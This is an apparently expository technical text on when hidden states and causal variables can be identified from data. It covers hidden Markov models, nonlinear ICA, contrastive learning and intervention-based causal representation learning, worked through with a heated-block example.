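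5. With the observation matrix known, the distribution of the next reading determines the transition probabilities.

The quantity H is

H = G + 2d log(2kn) + 2 log(4/δ) + 2,

where d is the number of free probabilities in the model, k the number of possible readings and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. With two states, two readings and two actions, d is 7: four for the transitions, one for the starting state and two for the sensor. An exact maximum-likelihood fit has G = 0. For δ = 0.05, √(H/n) is then about 0.126 after 10,000 steps and 0.015 after a million. A hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of 8.4 and not 10, because H contains log n. The actual bound multiplies these figures by a constant that depends on the system and can be large, and it applies only once n exceeds a threshold that also depends on the system.

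More data does not remove the effect of a systematic misfit. If a model loses 0.001 in log-likelihood at every step, then G = 0.001n, and √(H/n) cannot fall below √0.001, or about 0.03.

The theorem has four main assumptions. The last column of the table shows which of them can be weakened, based on the discussion by Zhang, Amin and colleagues.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it | Possible relaxation |
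|---|---|---|
| The observation matrix has full rank | Different mixtures of states give the same distribution of readings | Use several successive readings |
| Each action's transition matrix has full rank | The next reading says too little about the current state | Require it of all actions jointly |
| The behavior policy takes every action with positive probability after every reading | Different models fit the same records | Combine data from several policies |
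| The hidden state keeps returning to every value and forgets its starting point | Some states never appear in the data | Use many independent runs with varied starting states |

The second assumption excludes resets, because all columns of a reset's transition matrix are equal. A reset is an action that sends the block to the same state whatever state it was in before. The joint version of the assumption allows a reset if other actions compensate for it. The thermostat in the earlier example violates the third assumption.

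The bound still holds if an engineer uses prior knowledge to restrict the search, for example to models that obey the laws of heat flow, as long as those models include the true system. If the record also includes rewards with finitely many levels, the same renaming aligns the rewards with the states, provided a further independence condition holds.

### More states than observations

If a sensor has two possible readings and a block has three states, the observation matrix has two rows and three columns, so it cannot have full column rank. Several readings in a row can supply the missing information. With k possible readings, a window of m steps has kᵐ possible sequences, so it may separate up to kᵐ states. Whether it does can depend on the actions taken between readings, and the behavior policy must regularly carry out an action sequence that separates the states. Zhang, Amin and colleagues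 prove an error bound of the same order √(H/n) for this case, but under two further conditions, one of which is that any two states differ in their distribution of single readings.

That condition is needed even when a longer window separates the states. Suppose the block can be cool, warm or hot, and the sensor is bright only when the block is hot. The block starts out cool or warm with equal probability. The table shows two models, with the probabilities of moving to cool, warm and hot in that order.

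| Current state | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.525, 0.225, 0.25 |
| Warm | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.375, 0.275, 0.35 |
| Hot | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

In both models, the first bright reading comes at step 2 with probability 0.3, at step 3 with probability 0.2 and at step 4 with probability 0.142. The models also assign the same probability to every longer sequence of readings. But the claim "a warm block overheats in the next step with probability at most 0.36" is false in the first model and true in the second, and no amount of data can show which model is correct. Claims about readings alone don't have this problem, because the models agree on all of them.

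The example follows a general construction by Zhang, Amin and colleagues. Let G be a matrix that mixes the probabilities of cool and warm, here in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25, and replace each transition matrix T by G⁻¹TG. A dark reading is equally likely in both states, so it multiplies their probabilities by the same number, and mixing before the reading gives the same result as mixing after it. Each G in a long sequence then cancels with a G⁻¹. G also leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. If all transition probabilities are positive, a small enough amount of mixing keeps them positive, so the second model is valid. No general guarantee can therefore include systems with two such states, although some of them may still be identifiable. Bisimulation would not merge cool and warm, because they behave differently.

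The other condition is that past readings must sometimes shift the probabilities of the hidden states in every possible direction, by an amount that doesn't shrink too fast as the number of states grows. Without this condition, recovery that is possible in principle can be infeasible in practice. To show this, Zhang, Amin and colleagues construct pairs of systems with 2r states. In each system, r states each have a reading of their own, and the other r share two readings, which they produce with slightly different probabilities. The two systems differ in how likely certain transitions out of the states with shared readings are, but these differences cancel unless the past contains a run of at least r − 1 shared readings. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with r.

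As a result, no estimator can reliably reach an accuracy of order 1/S, where S is the number of states, with fewer than about ¼ × (16/13)^(S/2 − 2) observations. This minimum is roughly 170 million observations for 200 states and more than 10¹⁷ for 400. Two successive readings are enough to separate all the states in these systems, so the difficulty lies entirely in the past view. These systems are worst cases built for the proof, and an ordinary system of the same size may be far easier, but a general guarantee still has to include a condition that excludes the worst cases.

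### When the renaming changes from place to place

In step 4 of the likelihood argument, the shared observation matrix forced all actions to use the same renaming. Some problems have no such shared part. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, studies recordings in which the observations are visible and the actions are hidden, such as videos of several people operating the block with the controls out of view. The learner knows who made each recording and how many actions exist. For each observation o and demonstrator e,

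P(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ P(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o),

where o′ is the next observation and πₑ(a | o) is the probability that demonstrator e takes action a.

For a fixed o this is a two-way table, so it has the same ambiguity as the pairs of readings. For example, if a single demonstrator produces two equally likely outcomes, there may be two actions that each lead to a different outcome with certainty, or two that each favour a different outcome by 3 to 1. Schur resolves the ambiguity with two requirements. The demonstrators must use the actions in sufficiently different proportions, as they do if each action has a demonstrator who takes no other. The learner must also choose, among all factorizations that fit exactly, the one whose action effects span the smallest volume. This recovers the actions and their effects at every observation, up to a renaming.

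The renaming could still depend on the observation. Action 1 might mean "heat" when the block is on the left and "push" when it is on the right, and a planner using the model across the whole rail would make mistakes. Schur rules this out when effects change continuously and the space of observations is connected. At any observation o₀, let δ be the smallest distance between the true effects of two different actions. Close to o₀, every true and every learned effect has moved by less than δ/4, so a learned effect that matched "heat" at o₀ is still within δ/2 of "heat" and more than δ/2 away from every other action. The renaming therefore cannot change near o₀. Because the space is connected, a renaming that never changes locally is the same everywhere, and a few labelled actions are enough to determine it.

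The argument requires that different actions have different effects at every observation, that the space be connected, and that both the true and the learned effects be continuous. If the space falls into separate pieces, each piece can have its own renaming and needs its own labels. The argument also assumes an exact match at every observation. A trained network is usually continuous, but it could fit badly in a narrow band in the middle of the rail and swap the names from one side of the band to the other. Schur proposes a training objective based on the theory but reports no experiments, so how often this happens is unknown.

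### States made of several variables

So far the states have been an unstructured list. A real state is often a combination of several yes-or-no variables, such as "hot", "moving" and "fan broken". Three such variables make eight states, which can be renumbered in 8! = 40,320 ways. Most of these renumberings scramble the variables, so that no single learned variable corresponds to "hot".

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, show when the variables themselves can be recovered. In their model, K binary hidden variables may influence one another, and each observed variable depends on some of the hidden ones. Given the hidden variables, the observed ones are independent. An argument of Kruskal's type first reduces the ambiguity to a renumbering of the 2ᴷ states. If, in addition, no hidden variable's set of affected observed variables contains another's, the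 only remaining ambiguity is the order of the hidden variables and which value of each is called 0. For three hidden variables, that leaves 48 possibilities. A monotonicity condition, in effect that an observed variable responds most strongly when all of its hidden causes are present, fixes the 0 and 1 labels and leaves 6 possible orderings.

The result requires at least 2K + 1 observed variables with suitable dependencies, and every combination of hidden values must have positive probability. It holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, without interventions, data from several environments or side information. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns continuous variables and arbitrary observation maps. But the result relies on a strong assumption about the sensors, since noise that affects many pixels at once would violate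 the independence condition.

The theorem identifies the causal graph among the hidden variables only up to Markov equivalence, meaning it cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same conditional independences. If "hot" and "fan broken" are correlated and nothing else is connected to them, the data do not determine whether heat breaks the fan or a broken fan lets the block overheat.

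## Nonlinear independent component analysis: using time and side information

With finitely many hidden states, a third reading removed the ambiguity that pairs of readings leave. Continuous states have a similar remedy. Along with each image, the learner records a variable c that changes the distribution of the hidden state, such as the day, the operator or the previous image. A false state then has to fit the data in every one of these contexts with a single observation map. (Most papers call this variable u, the letter used here for the learned state.)

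### Three days of recordings

Suppose the block's position and temperature fluctuate independently around fixed settings. Let s₁ and s₂ be their deviations from these settings, in suitable units, both Gaussian with mean zero. The size of the fluctuations varies from day to day.

| Day | Variance of s₁ | Variance of s₂ | 1/variance of s₁ | 1/variance of s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
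| Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |

The learner has the images and knows the day. With enough data it can determine the density of the images on each day. If x = g(s), the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x | day) = −½(s₁²/v₁ + s₂²/v₂) − log vol(x) + constant,

where v₁ and v₂ are that day's variances and vol(x) is the factor by which g stretches volume near x. This factor is unknown because g is unknown, but it is the same every day. Subtracting Monday's log density from the other two therefore removes it. After multiplying by −2 and dropping the constants, two quantities remain:

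D(Tuesday) = s₁² + 2s₂²

D(Wednesday) = 2s₁² + s₂²

These are two equations in two unknowns. For an image with D(Tuesday) = 9 and D(Wednesday) = 6, solving them gives s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 4 without inverting g.

The learner isn't given the coefficients 1, 2, 2 and 1, so another model may fit the same densities with its own coordinates u₁ and u₂ and its own variances. The two models then satisfy s₁² = a·u₁² + b·u₂² + d for some constants a, b and d. The left side reaches its smallest value, zero, at every state with the block at its set position, and these states form a curve. If a and b are both positive, the right side is smallest only at u = (0, 0). If either is negative, the right side has no smallest value. So one of them is zero and the other positive, and s₁ depends on a single learned coordinate. The same holds for s₂, so the learner recovers both variables up to order, sign and scale.

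Now suppose a faulty power supply disturbs both variables together, giving each a variance of 1 on Monday, 1/2 on Tuesday and 1/3 on Wednesday. Then D(Tuesday) = s₁² + s₂² and D(Wednesday) = 2(s₁² + s₂²). The second equation is twice the first, so it adds no information, and the images determine only how far the state is from its average. The distance-dependent rotation preserves both this distance and the distribution of the state on each of the three days. The scrambled model therefore fits all three days, and it would fit any number of further days on which the two variances are equal. Variances that differ but keep a fixed ratio cause the same failure, because rescaling the coordinates makes them equal.

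### The general theorem

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general version for n hidden variables. It makes three main assumptions.

- **Observations.** x = g(s) + noise, where g never maps two states to the same point. The noise is independent of the state, and its characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its density) is zero at most on a set of measure zero. Gaussian noise qualifies.
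- **Sources.** Given c, the coordinates of s are independent, and each has a density of the form p(sᵢ | c) = bᵢ(sᵢ)/Zᵢ(c) · exp(λᵢ₁(c)qᵢ₁(sᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(c)qᵢₖ(sᵢ)). The k functions qᵢⱼ are the sufficient statistics of the source. They must be differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
- **Sufficient variability.** There are nk + 1 contexts c₀, c₁, …, cₙₖ for which the nk vectors λ(cₗ) − λ(c₀) are linearly independent. Here λ(c) lists all nk parameters.

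Densities of this form make up an exponential family, and the context affects them only through the parameters λ. A Gaussian with mean zero and changing variance has k = 1, q(s) = s² and λ = −1/(2 × variance). If the mean also changes, k = 2 and the statistics are s and s². Ten such variables need 21 contexts.

Under these assumptions, any two models that give the same distribution of images in every context satisfy

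q(s) = A q̃(u) + d,

where q(s) and q̃(u) list the nk statistics of the two models, A is an invertible matrix and d is a constant vector. So the statistics of the true state are an affine function of the statistics of the learned state.

Further conditions strengthen this to recovery up to permutation and componentwise transformations. If k is at least 2, it is enough that the statistics are twice differentiable and that g has all its mixed second derivatives. If k = 1, the statistics must not be monotonic, and g must have continuous partial derivatives. The function s² in the example is not monotonic because it falls and then rises.

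Gaussian sources whose means change while their variances stay fixed do not meet this condition, since their only statistic is s itself. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the matrix A then cannot be reduced to a permutation, because rotating the state and its means together gives another model with the same images. The state can still be recovered up to an affine map, which a few thermometer readings can determine.

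### How the proof works

The proof follows the three-day example, with extra steps for the noise and for the matrix A.

1. Noise blurs the distribution of g(s) in a known way. In terms of Fourier transforms, blurring is multiplication by the characteristic function of the noise. Dividing by that function shows that two models with equal noisy distributions also have equal noise-free ones.
2. Write the log density of the noise-free image in both models. Each side has a volume term and a term for the functions bᵢ, which depend on x alone, and a normalizing term, which depends on c alone. Subtracting the equation for c₀ from the equation for cₗ removes everything that depends on x alone. The result is (λ(cₗ) − λ(c₀))·q(s) = (λ̃(cₗ) − λ̃(c₀))·q̃(u) + constant.
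3. Stack the nk equations. With the differences λ(cₗ) − λ(c₀) as the columns of L, this gives Lᵀq(s) = L̃ᵀq̃(u) + constant. The variability condition makes L invertible, so A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ.
4. As s varies, q(s) moves in all nk directions. It could not do so if A lost a dimension, so A is invertible too.
5. For k = 1, the argument about smallest values shows that each row of A has a single non-zero entry. For k ≥ 2, differentiate the relation with respect to two different coordinates of the true state, sᵢ and sⱼ. The side with q(s) vanishes, because each true statistic depends on only one coordinate. On the other side, two or more statistics per coordinate give enough independent slopes and curvatures to force (∂uₐ/∂sᵢ)(∂uₐ/∂sⱼ) = 0 for every learned coordinate uₐ. Hence no learned coordinate responds to two true ones.

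Khemakhem and colleagues estimated such a model by training a variational autoencoder, the iVAE, in which the assumed distribution of the latent state depends on c. The iVAE finds the right equivalence class if it has unlimited data, training reaches a global optimum, and the encoder can represent the exact posterior. In their simulations with five sources and 40 time segments, the correlation between learned and true sources exceeded 0.95, while three kinds of autoencoder that ignored the segment labels failed to recover the sources.

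On the CausalVerse benchmark, Li and colleagues combined causal constraints with reconstruction, contrastive and masked-prediction objectives, and found that how much a constraint helped depended strongly on the objective used with it.

### Learning by telling contexts apart

Estimating the density of images is hard, but the proof only uses differences between log densities, and a classifier can learn those. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, had already built a method on this fact. They cut a time series into segments and train a network to name the segment from which each data point comes. For segments of equal length, the best possible classifier satisfies

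wₘ·h(x) + bₘ = log p(x | segment m) − log p(x | segment 1),

where h(x) is the last hidden layer and wₘ and bₘ are the weights of the output for segment m. If each source has one statistic q and the segments change the sources in n independent ways, then q(s) is an affine function of h(x). Ordinary linear ICA can undo the remaining mixture, because the q(sᵢ) are independent and not Gaussian. If q rises or falls steadily with |s|, the sources themselves are then identifiable up to componentwise maps.

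A network can also classify the segments well without separating the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues showed this with data they constructed so that one observed variable was enough to tell the segments apart.

Many signals have no distinct segments. Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, use the order of the data instead. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs whose second member comes from a random time. If each source depends strongly enough on its own past, in a way that Gaussian processes do not, the training recovers the sources componentwise. For Gaussian sources, it undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixture.

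Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, put both methods into one framework. Its classifier separates true pairs (x, c) from pairs with a shuffled c, where c may be the time, past observations, a class label or a sound that accompanies the image. The sources need not belong to an exponential family. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives another example, in which c is a second, slightly perturbed view of the same scene through a different observation map.

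Using a label computed from the image itself as c generally breaks the independence assumption. If c indicates whether s₁ + s₂ is positive, then among the positive cases a low s₁ implies a high s₂, even if the two are independent across all cases.

The variability condition in this framework asks for 2n + 1 contexts. Song (2026), in *Sequence Model 2*, explains the number. If the learned coordinates are independent given c, the mixed second derivative of their log density is zero for every pair i ≠ j. Rewriting this in terms of the true state and subtracting two contexts leaves

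Σₖ [αₖ · ∂²sₖ/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ + βₖ · (∂sₖ/∂uᵢ)(∂sₖ/∂uⱼ)] = 0,

where αₖ and βₖ are the changes in the first and second derivatives of log p(sₖ | c) between the two contexts. For each pair i, j there are 2n unknown expressions, and each context beyond the first supplies one equation. With 2n independent equations all the unknowns are zero, including the products (∂sₖ/∂uᵢ)(∂sₖ/∂uⱼ), so each true coordinate depends on only one learned coordinate.

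Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove that sources with a single statistic can never meet this condition. For such sources, one number λₖ(c) sets both αₖ and βₖ, so the contexts supply at most n independent equations. The three-day example does not meet the condition, although its variables are identifiable. The conditions in these theorems are sufficient, so failing one does not prove that recovery is impossible.

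*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) does not assume independent coordinates. It assumes that the states are spread uniformly over a sphere and that each observation comes with a partner whose state s′ has a density proportional to exp(κ s·s′) for some constant κ. The encoder also maps to a sphere. The usual contrastive loss, which rewards the model for picking out the true partner among random observations, is smallest when the scaled dot product of two learned states equals κ s·s′ up to a constant. The map from true to learned states then preserves dot products, so it is a rotation or a reflection.

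| Method | Context | Main assumption about the state | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning (2016) | Time segment | Independent sources with one statistic each, which the segments change in n independent ways | The statistics up to an affine map; linear ICA then separates them |
| Permutation-contrastive learning (2017) | Previous observation | Independent stationary sources with strong, non-Gaussian dependence on their past | Each source componentwise; for Gaussian sources, a linear mixture |
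| Generalized contrastive learning (2018) | Any suitable observed variable | Sources independent given c; 2n + 1 sufficiently different contexts | Each source componentwise |
| iVAE (2019) | Any suitable observed variable | Exponential-family sources independent given c; nk + 1 sufficiently different contexts | The statistics up to an affine map; usually each source componentwise |
| Contrastive learning on a sphere (2021) | A paired observation | Uniform states on a sphere; partners lie close together | The state up to a rotation or reflection |

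### From independent sources to dynamics

In most machines, the variables affect one another. A block may cool faster near a fan at one end of the rail, so its next temperature depends on its position. Theorems for dynamical systems therefore assume only that the coordinates of the next state are independent given the whole previous state. The previous state takes the role of c. If g is invertible, the previous image determines that state, so every video already contains the context, as *Sequence Model 3* (Song, 2026) points out. In a world model, the context can also include the action.

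Because the previous state varies continuously, a derivative with respect to it replaces the difference between two contexts. The variability condition now concerns how the first and second derivatives of log p(s′ₖ | s) with respect to s′ₖ change with s. Additive Gaussian noise with constant variance σ² violates this condition. If s′ₖ is fₖ(s) plus such noise, the second derivative is −1/σ² for every s, however nonlinear fₖ is. Componentwise recovery this way requires non-Gaussian noise or noise whose variance depends on the previous state.

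With constant Gaussian noise, the context shifts only the mean. This is the exceptional case of the iVAE theorem, and recovery is still affine if the predicted next states do not all lie in one hyperplane (for two variables, on one line). *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (González Laiz et al., 2025) proves a contrastive counterpart. The method trains an encoder and a dynamics model F together so that F maps each learned state close to the next one. For invertible dynamics with Gaussian noise, the learned state is an affine function Hs + d of the true state s, and F matches the true dynamics under the same affine map. A planner can use the encoder and F without knowing H.

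Knowing the states also determines the transition probabilities for the contexts that occur in the data, but not how the noise acts. Suppose s is a cart's position on a track, measured from the middle, and ε is the push from a gust of wind, distributed symmetrically around zero. The rules s′ = s + ε and s′ = s + sign(s)·ε give the same transition probabilities, but under the second rule a gust that pushes the cart to the right on one half of the track pushes it to the left on the other. The two rules can therefore give different answers about where the same gust would have sent the cart from another starting point.

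Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (*Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, 2025) also recover the transition function. In their model, each state variable has its own noise variable, s′ₖ = fₖ(s, εₖ), and the map from (ε, s) to (s′, s) is invertible. The noise must also vary enough, either between labelled regimes or through dependence on its own past. Under these assumptions, they prove that the states and the noise are identifiable up to permutation and componentwise maps, and the transition function follows from these. Their example is a cart balancing a pole in the wind. Recordings can satisfy the assumptions if they cover several sufficiently different wind conditions, but not if the wind is constant. Additional randomness, for instance in the controller, breaks the invertibility.

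Regimes may also blend into each other. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) models the dynamics at each moment as a weighted mixture of K basic mechanisms and trains on labelled recordings of each pure mechanism. For the block, the basic mechanisms could be "fan working" and "fan broken", and a worn bearing would slowly shift the weight from the first to the second. Under the paper's conditions, the state is identifiable componentwise, and least squares can then estimate the weights from unlabelled recordings.

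For a recording of N steps in which the weights change by a fixed total amount, the main term of the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3), so eight times as many steps cut it to a quarter. A second term does not shrink with N, because it comes from an approximation whose error grows with the square of the largest difference between the mechanisms. The guarantee allows at most n + 1 mechanisms for n state variables, though Fan and colleagues found that recovery can succeed with more when only a few are active at once. In their experiments, the correlation between estimated and true weights reached 0.99. The guarantee does not cover a fan that fails in a way the mixture does not include.

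### Where the guarantees fail

**Influence within a single time step.** Suppose pushing the block warms it by friction between two frames, so that T′ depends on the past but also contains the term 0.5p′. Position and temperature are then no longer independent given the previous state, but p and T − 0.5p are. If the noise varies enough, p and T − 0.5p satisfy all the conditions, so the uniqueness theorem applies to them and the method will recover T − 0.5p instead of the temperature. This coordinate equals 79 in both of the states (0, 79) and (10, 84), although only the first is below 80 degrees. A slower camera makes the problem worse, because more happens between frames. Other identifiability theorems allow such instantaneous effects, but they need further assumptions.

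**Too little variation.** Estimates deteriorate long before linear independence fails. If the example instead had D(Tuesday) = s₁² + s₂² and D(Wednesday) = 2s₁² + 2.1s₂², both unknowns would still be identifiable, with s₂² = 10 × (D(Wednesday) − 2D(Tuesday)). But an error of 0.05 in D(Wednesday) would become an error of 0.5 in s₂². The behavior policy can cause this lack of variation, as when a controller holds the temperature almost constant and so removes the variation that would have distinguished temperature from position.

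The proofs compare models with the same n and the same k. If the learned state has the wrong number of coordinates, A is no longer square and the step that inverts it fails. When only some of the sources change from segment to segment, time-contrastive learning can recover those and leave out the stationary ones, but the user has to know how many sources change and give the network that many outputs.

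**Observations that do not determine the state.** Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, such as binary sensor readings. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, because a map from continuous states to finitely many readings cannot be injective. Their simulations suggest that recovery may be possible anyway.

A single video frame of a cart and pole, like a still of a pendulum, does not show velocity, so each observation has to combine several frames. Even then, if the previous position and velocity determine the next position exactly, with no added noise, the next position has no conditional density and the derivatives in the variability condition are undefined.

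## Causal representation learning: using interventions

The methods of the previous section fail when hidden variables influence one another within a single time step, as when friction from a push warms the block. Causal representation learning deals with such variables. Independence can no longer be used to identify the true variables, so many of its theorems use interventions, which change the mechanism behind one variable and leave the others unchanged.

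### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each hidden variable,

sᵢ = fᵢ(parents of sᵢ, εᵢ).

The parents of sᵢ are the variables that influence it directly, and the noise terms ε₁, …, εₙ are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must not contain cycles. The joint density is then a product of n factors, p(s₁ | parents of s₁) × … × p(sₙ | parents of sₙ), and each factor describes one mechanism.

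An intervention replaces some of these equations and keeps the rest. Suppose the heater warms one end of the rail more than the other, so that the block's temperature depends on its position. Three kinds of intervention on the temperature are possible:

- A soft (or imperfect) intervention changes the equation for T but may leave T dependent on p. Turning up the heater, for instance, makes the temperature rise more steeply along the rail.
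- A hard (or perfect) intervention removes the dependence on p, although T may still be random. A device could bring the block to a randomly drawn temperature wherever it sits.
- A do-intervention is a hard intervention that holds T at a fixed value, such as 60 degrees.

### Two causal directions with the same observations

In the next example, p and T are measured as deviations from their averages, in suitable units, and all the noise is Gaussian. In one model, the position affects the temperature. In the other, the temperature affects the position, because an automatic arm slides the block along the rail as it heats up.

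| | Position causes temperature | Temperature causes position |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | p = ε₁, T = p + ε₂ | T = ε₂, p = T/2 + ε₁ |
| Noise variances | 1 for p, 1 for T | 1/2 for p, 2 for T |
| Variance of p, variance of T, covariance | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| p when someone sets T = 2 | Mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 1, variance 1/2 |
| T when someone sets p = 2 | Mean 2, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 2 |

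Without interventions, both models give the same joint distribution, so no number of snapshots can distinguish them. Their predictions differ when someone sets either variable from outside. If position and temperature were measured directly and had no common cause, one such experiment would show which one causes the other.

Hidden variables allow a third explanation. Let u₁ = p and u₂ = T − p. These are independent, so the model has no arrows, and its observation map adds them to produce the temperature. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution", because it replaces the causal variables with their independent noise terms. Intervening on the position doesn't rule this model out, because the distribution of u₁ changes and that of u₂ stays the same, as expected for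 two unrelated variables.

### The linear case: one intervention changes one row

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) work out which interventions are enough for identifiability when the causal equations and the observation map x = Gs are both linear. The learner has a baseline data set and further data sets, each from an intervention on one hidden variable.

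Solving the causal equations for the noise, scaled to variance 1, gives Bs = ε, where each row of B corresponds to one variable. For p = ε₁ and T = p + ε₂, the rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's row.

The learner can estimate the precision matrix Θ of the observations, which is the inverse of their covariance matrix. If H is the inverse of G and bᵢ is the i-th row of B, then

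Θ = HᵀBᵀBH = Σᵢ (bᵢH)ᵀ(bᵢH).

Each variable contributes one term of rank one. An intervention that changes bᵢ to bᵢ′ therefore changes the precision matrix by

(bᵢ′H)ᵀ(bᵢ′H) − (bᵢH)ᵀ(bᵢH),

which has rank at most two. If variable i has no parents, both rows have a single non-zero entry in the same place, and the rank is one. If it has parents, the rank is two, except for soft interventions that merely rescale the row. The rank thus shows whether the variable behind the intervention has causes among the other hidden variables.

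To see how this reveals the variables, suppose two sensors read x₁ = 2p + T and x₂ = p + T. The learner has three data sets but doesn't know these formulas.

| Data set | What happened | Precision matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Θ₀ = [5, −7; −7, 10] |
| First intervention | Someone placed the block at random, with variance 1/4 | Θ₁ = [8, −10; −10, 13] |
| Second intervention | Someone set T at random, regardless of p, with variance 1 | Θ₂ = [2, −3; −3, 5] |

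1. Θ₁ − Θ₀ = [3, −3; −3, 3] = 3 (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1). This has rank one, so the first target has no causes, and it is proportional to x₁ − x₂. This combination is indeed p.
2. Θ₂ − Θ₀ = [−3, 4; 4, −5] has rank two, so the second target has a cause, which can only be the first.
3. The first target contributes a(1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1) to Θ₀ for some a, and what remains must have rank one. The determinant of the remainder is 1 − a, so a = 1. The remainder is [4, −6; −6, 9] = (−2, 3)ᵀ(−2, 3).
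4. The second intervention left the mechanism for p alone, so p contributes the same term to Θ₂. Subtracting it leaves [1, −2; −2, 4] = (−1, 2)ᵀ(−1, 2). The second target is therefore proportional to −x₁ + 2x₂, which is T.
5. The remainder from step 3 belongs to −2x₁ + 3x₂, which equals T − p. At baseline, then, T is p plus independent noise.

The scale and sign of each variable are still a matter of convention. For more variables, Squires and colleagues start with those that have no causes and work down the graph. They prove that one hard intervention on each of the d hidden variables is enough, and that in the worst case d interventions are necessary. When the variables are measured directly, d − 1 are enough. In the example, without the second intervention the learner could not rule out the model with coordinates p and T − p, which fits both remaining data sets exactly. The learner does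 not need to know in advance which variable each intervention hit, and for typical parameter values it can also tell from the ranks whether two hard interventions had the same target.

In simulations with five hidden and ten observed variables, Squires and colleagues found that the errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. When they took the parameters from a model fitted to gene-expression data from 90,000 cells, the effects were weaker, and they used between one million and 100 million samples. They describe their results on the real cells as exploratory.

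### Why soft interventions leave a variable mixed with its causes

Write the equation for the temperature as T = bp + ε, and define a new coordinate u₂ = T + cp for any number c. Then

u₂ = (b + c)p + ε,

which is again a linear causal equation with p as the parent. Suppose a soft intervention changes b to b′. In the recoded model it changes b + c to b′ + c, so it still looks like a soft intervention on a single variable. Interventions on p leave the equation for u₂ alone, as they should. Every value of c therefore fits all the data sets. A hard intervention resolves the ambiguity, because it makes T independent of p, and T + cp is then independent of p only if c = 0.

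A soft intervention that changes only the amount of noise is even less informative. With c = −b, the coordinate u₂ is just the noise and doesn't depend on p in any data set, so even the arrow between the two variables disappears. Squires and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. One soft intervention per variable then reveals which variables are upstream of which, but not which influences are direct.

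How far the mixing extends depends on what else the temperature affects. Suppose T controls the speed of a cooling fan, and the position has no direct influence on the fan. Since T = u₂ − cp, the recoded model must include an extra arrow from position to fan speed, so a learner that looks for the graph with the fewest arrows can reject it. If the position already influenced the fan directly, the recoding would add no arrow. In general, a variable may stay mixed with a parent that is also a parent of all its children. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term "surrounding parents" for such parents.

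A variable without children satisfies this condition for every parent it has. This complicates safety verification because the quantity in a safety requirement, such as the temperature of a component, is often the last effect in the chain. A few thermometer readings are enough to determine c in the linear case, but not when the equations are nonlinear, because c can then be a whole function of the position.

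### Curved observation maps

Camera images depend nonlinearly on position and temperature. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the observation map to be a polynomial and uses a two-stage method.

They first show that if a polynomial decoder of the same degree as the true one reconstructs the data perfectly, it recovers the state up to an affine map, provided the coefficients satisfy a rank condition. For example, suppose there is one hidden variable s, the learned variable is u, and both decoders have degree two. Because the decoders must give the same output, u and u² are both polynomials in s of degree at most two. If u had degree two, u² would have degree four, so u must be linear in s.

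Do-interventions then remove the remaining mixing. Suppose one data set contains only images of a block held at 60 degrees, and the learner is trained to keep some coordinate uₖ constant on it. From the affine result, uₖ = αp + βT + c. The position p still varies in this data set, so uₖ can be constant only if α = 0. One such data set per variable recovers all the variables up to order, shift and scale. For general smooth maps, Ahuja and colleagues recover the variables only approximately, and they need data sets that fix each variable at many different values.

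Their proof doesn't use the causal graph, which could even contain cycles. It also holds however the temperature came to be 60 degrees, even if someone picked out the frames in which the block happened to be that warm.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth invertible observation map and any smooth mechanisms, but they require two different hard interventions on each variable. Suppose one data set has temperatures drawn around 60 degrees and another has temperatures drawn around 70, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 and regardless of position. As in the example with three days of recordings, subtracting the log densities of an image under the two data sets removes the unknown volume factor. The unchanged mechanisms of the other variables also cancel, which leaves

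−(T − 60)²/50 + (T − 70)²/50 = 26 − 0.4T.

In any other model that fits the two data sets as hard interventions on one of its own coordinates, the same difference must depend on that coordinate alone. The temperature is therefore a function of a single learned coordinate. If the interventions were soft, the difference would generally depend on the position too, and the argument would fail.

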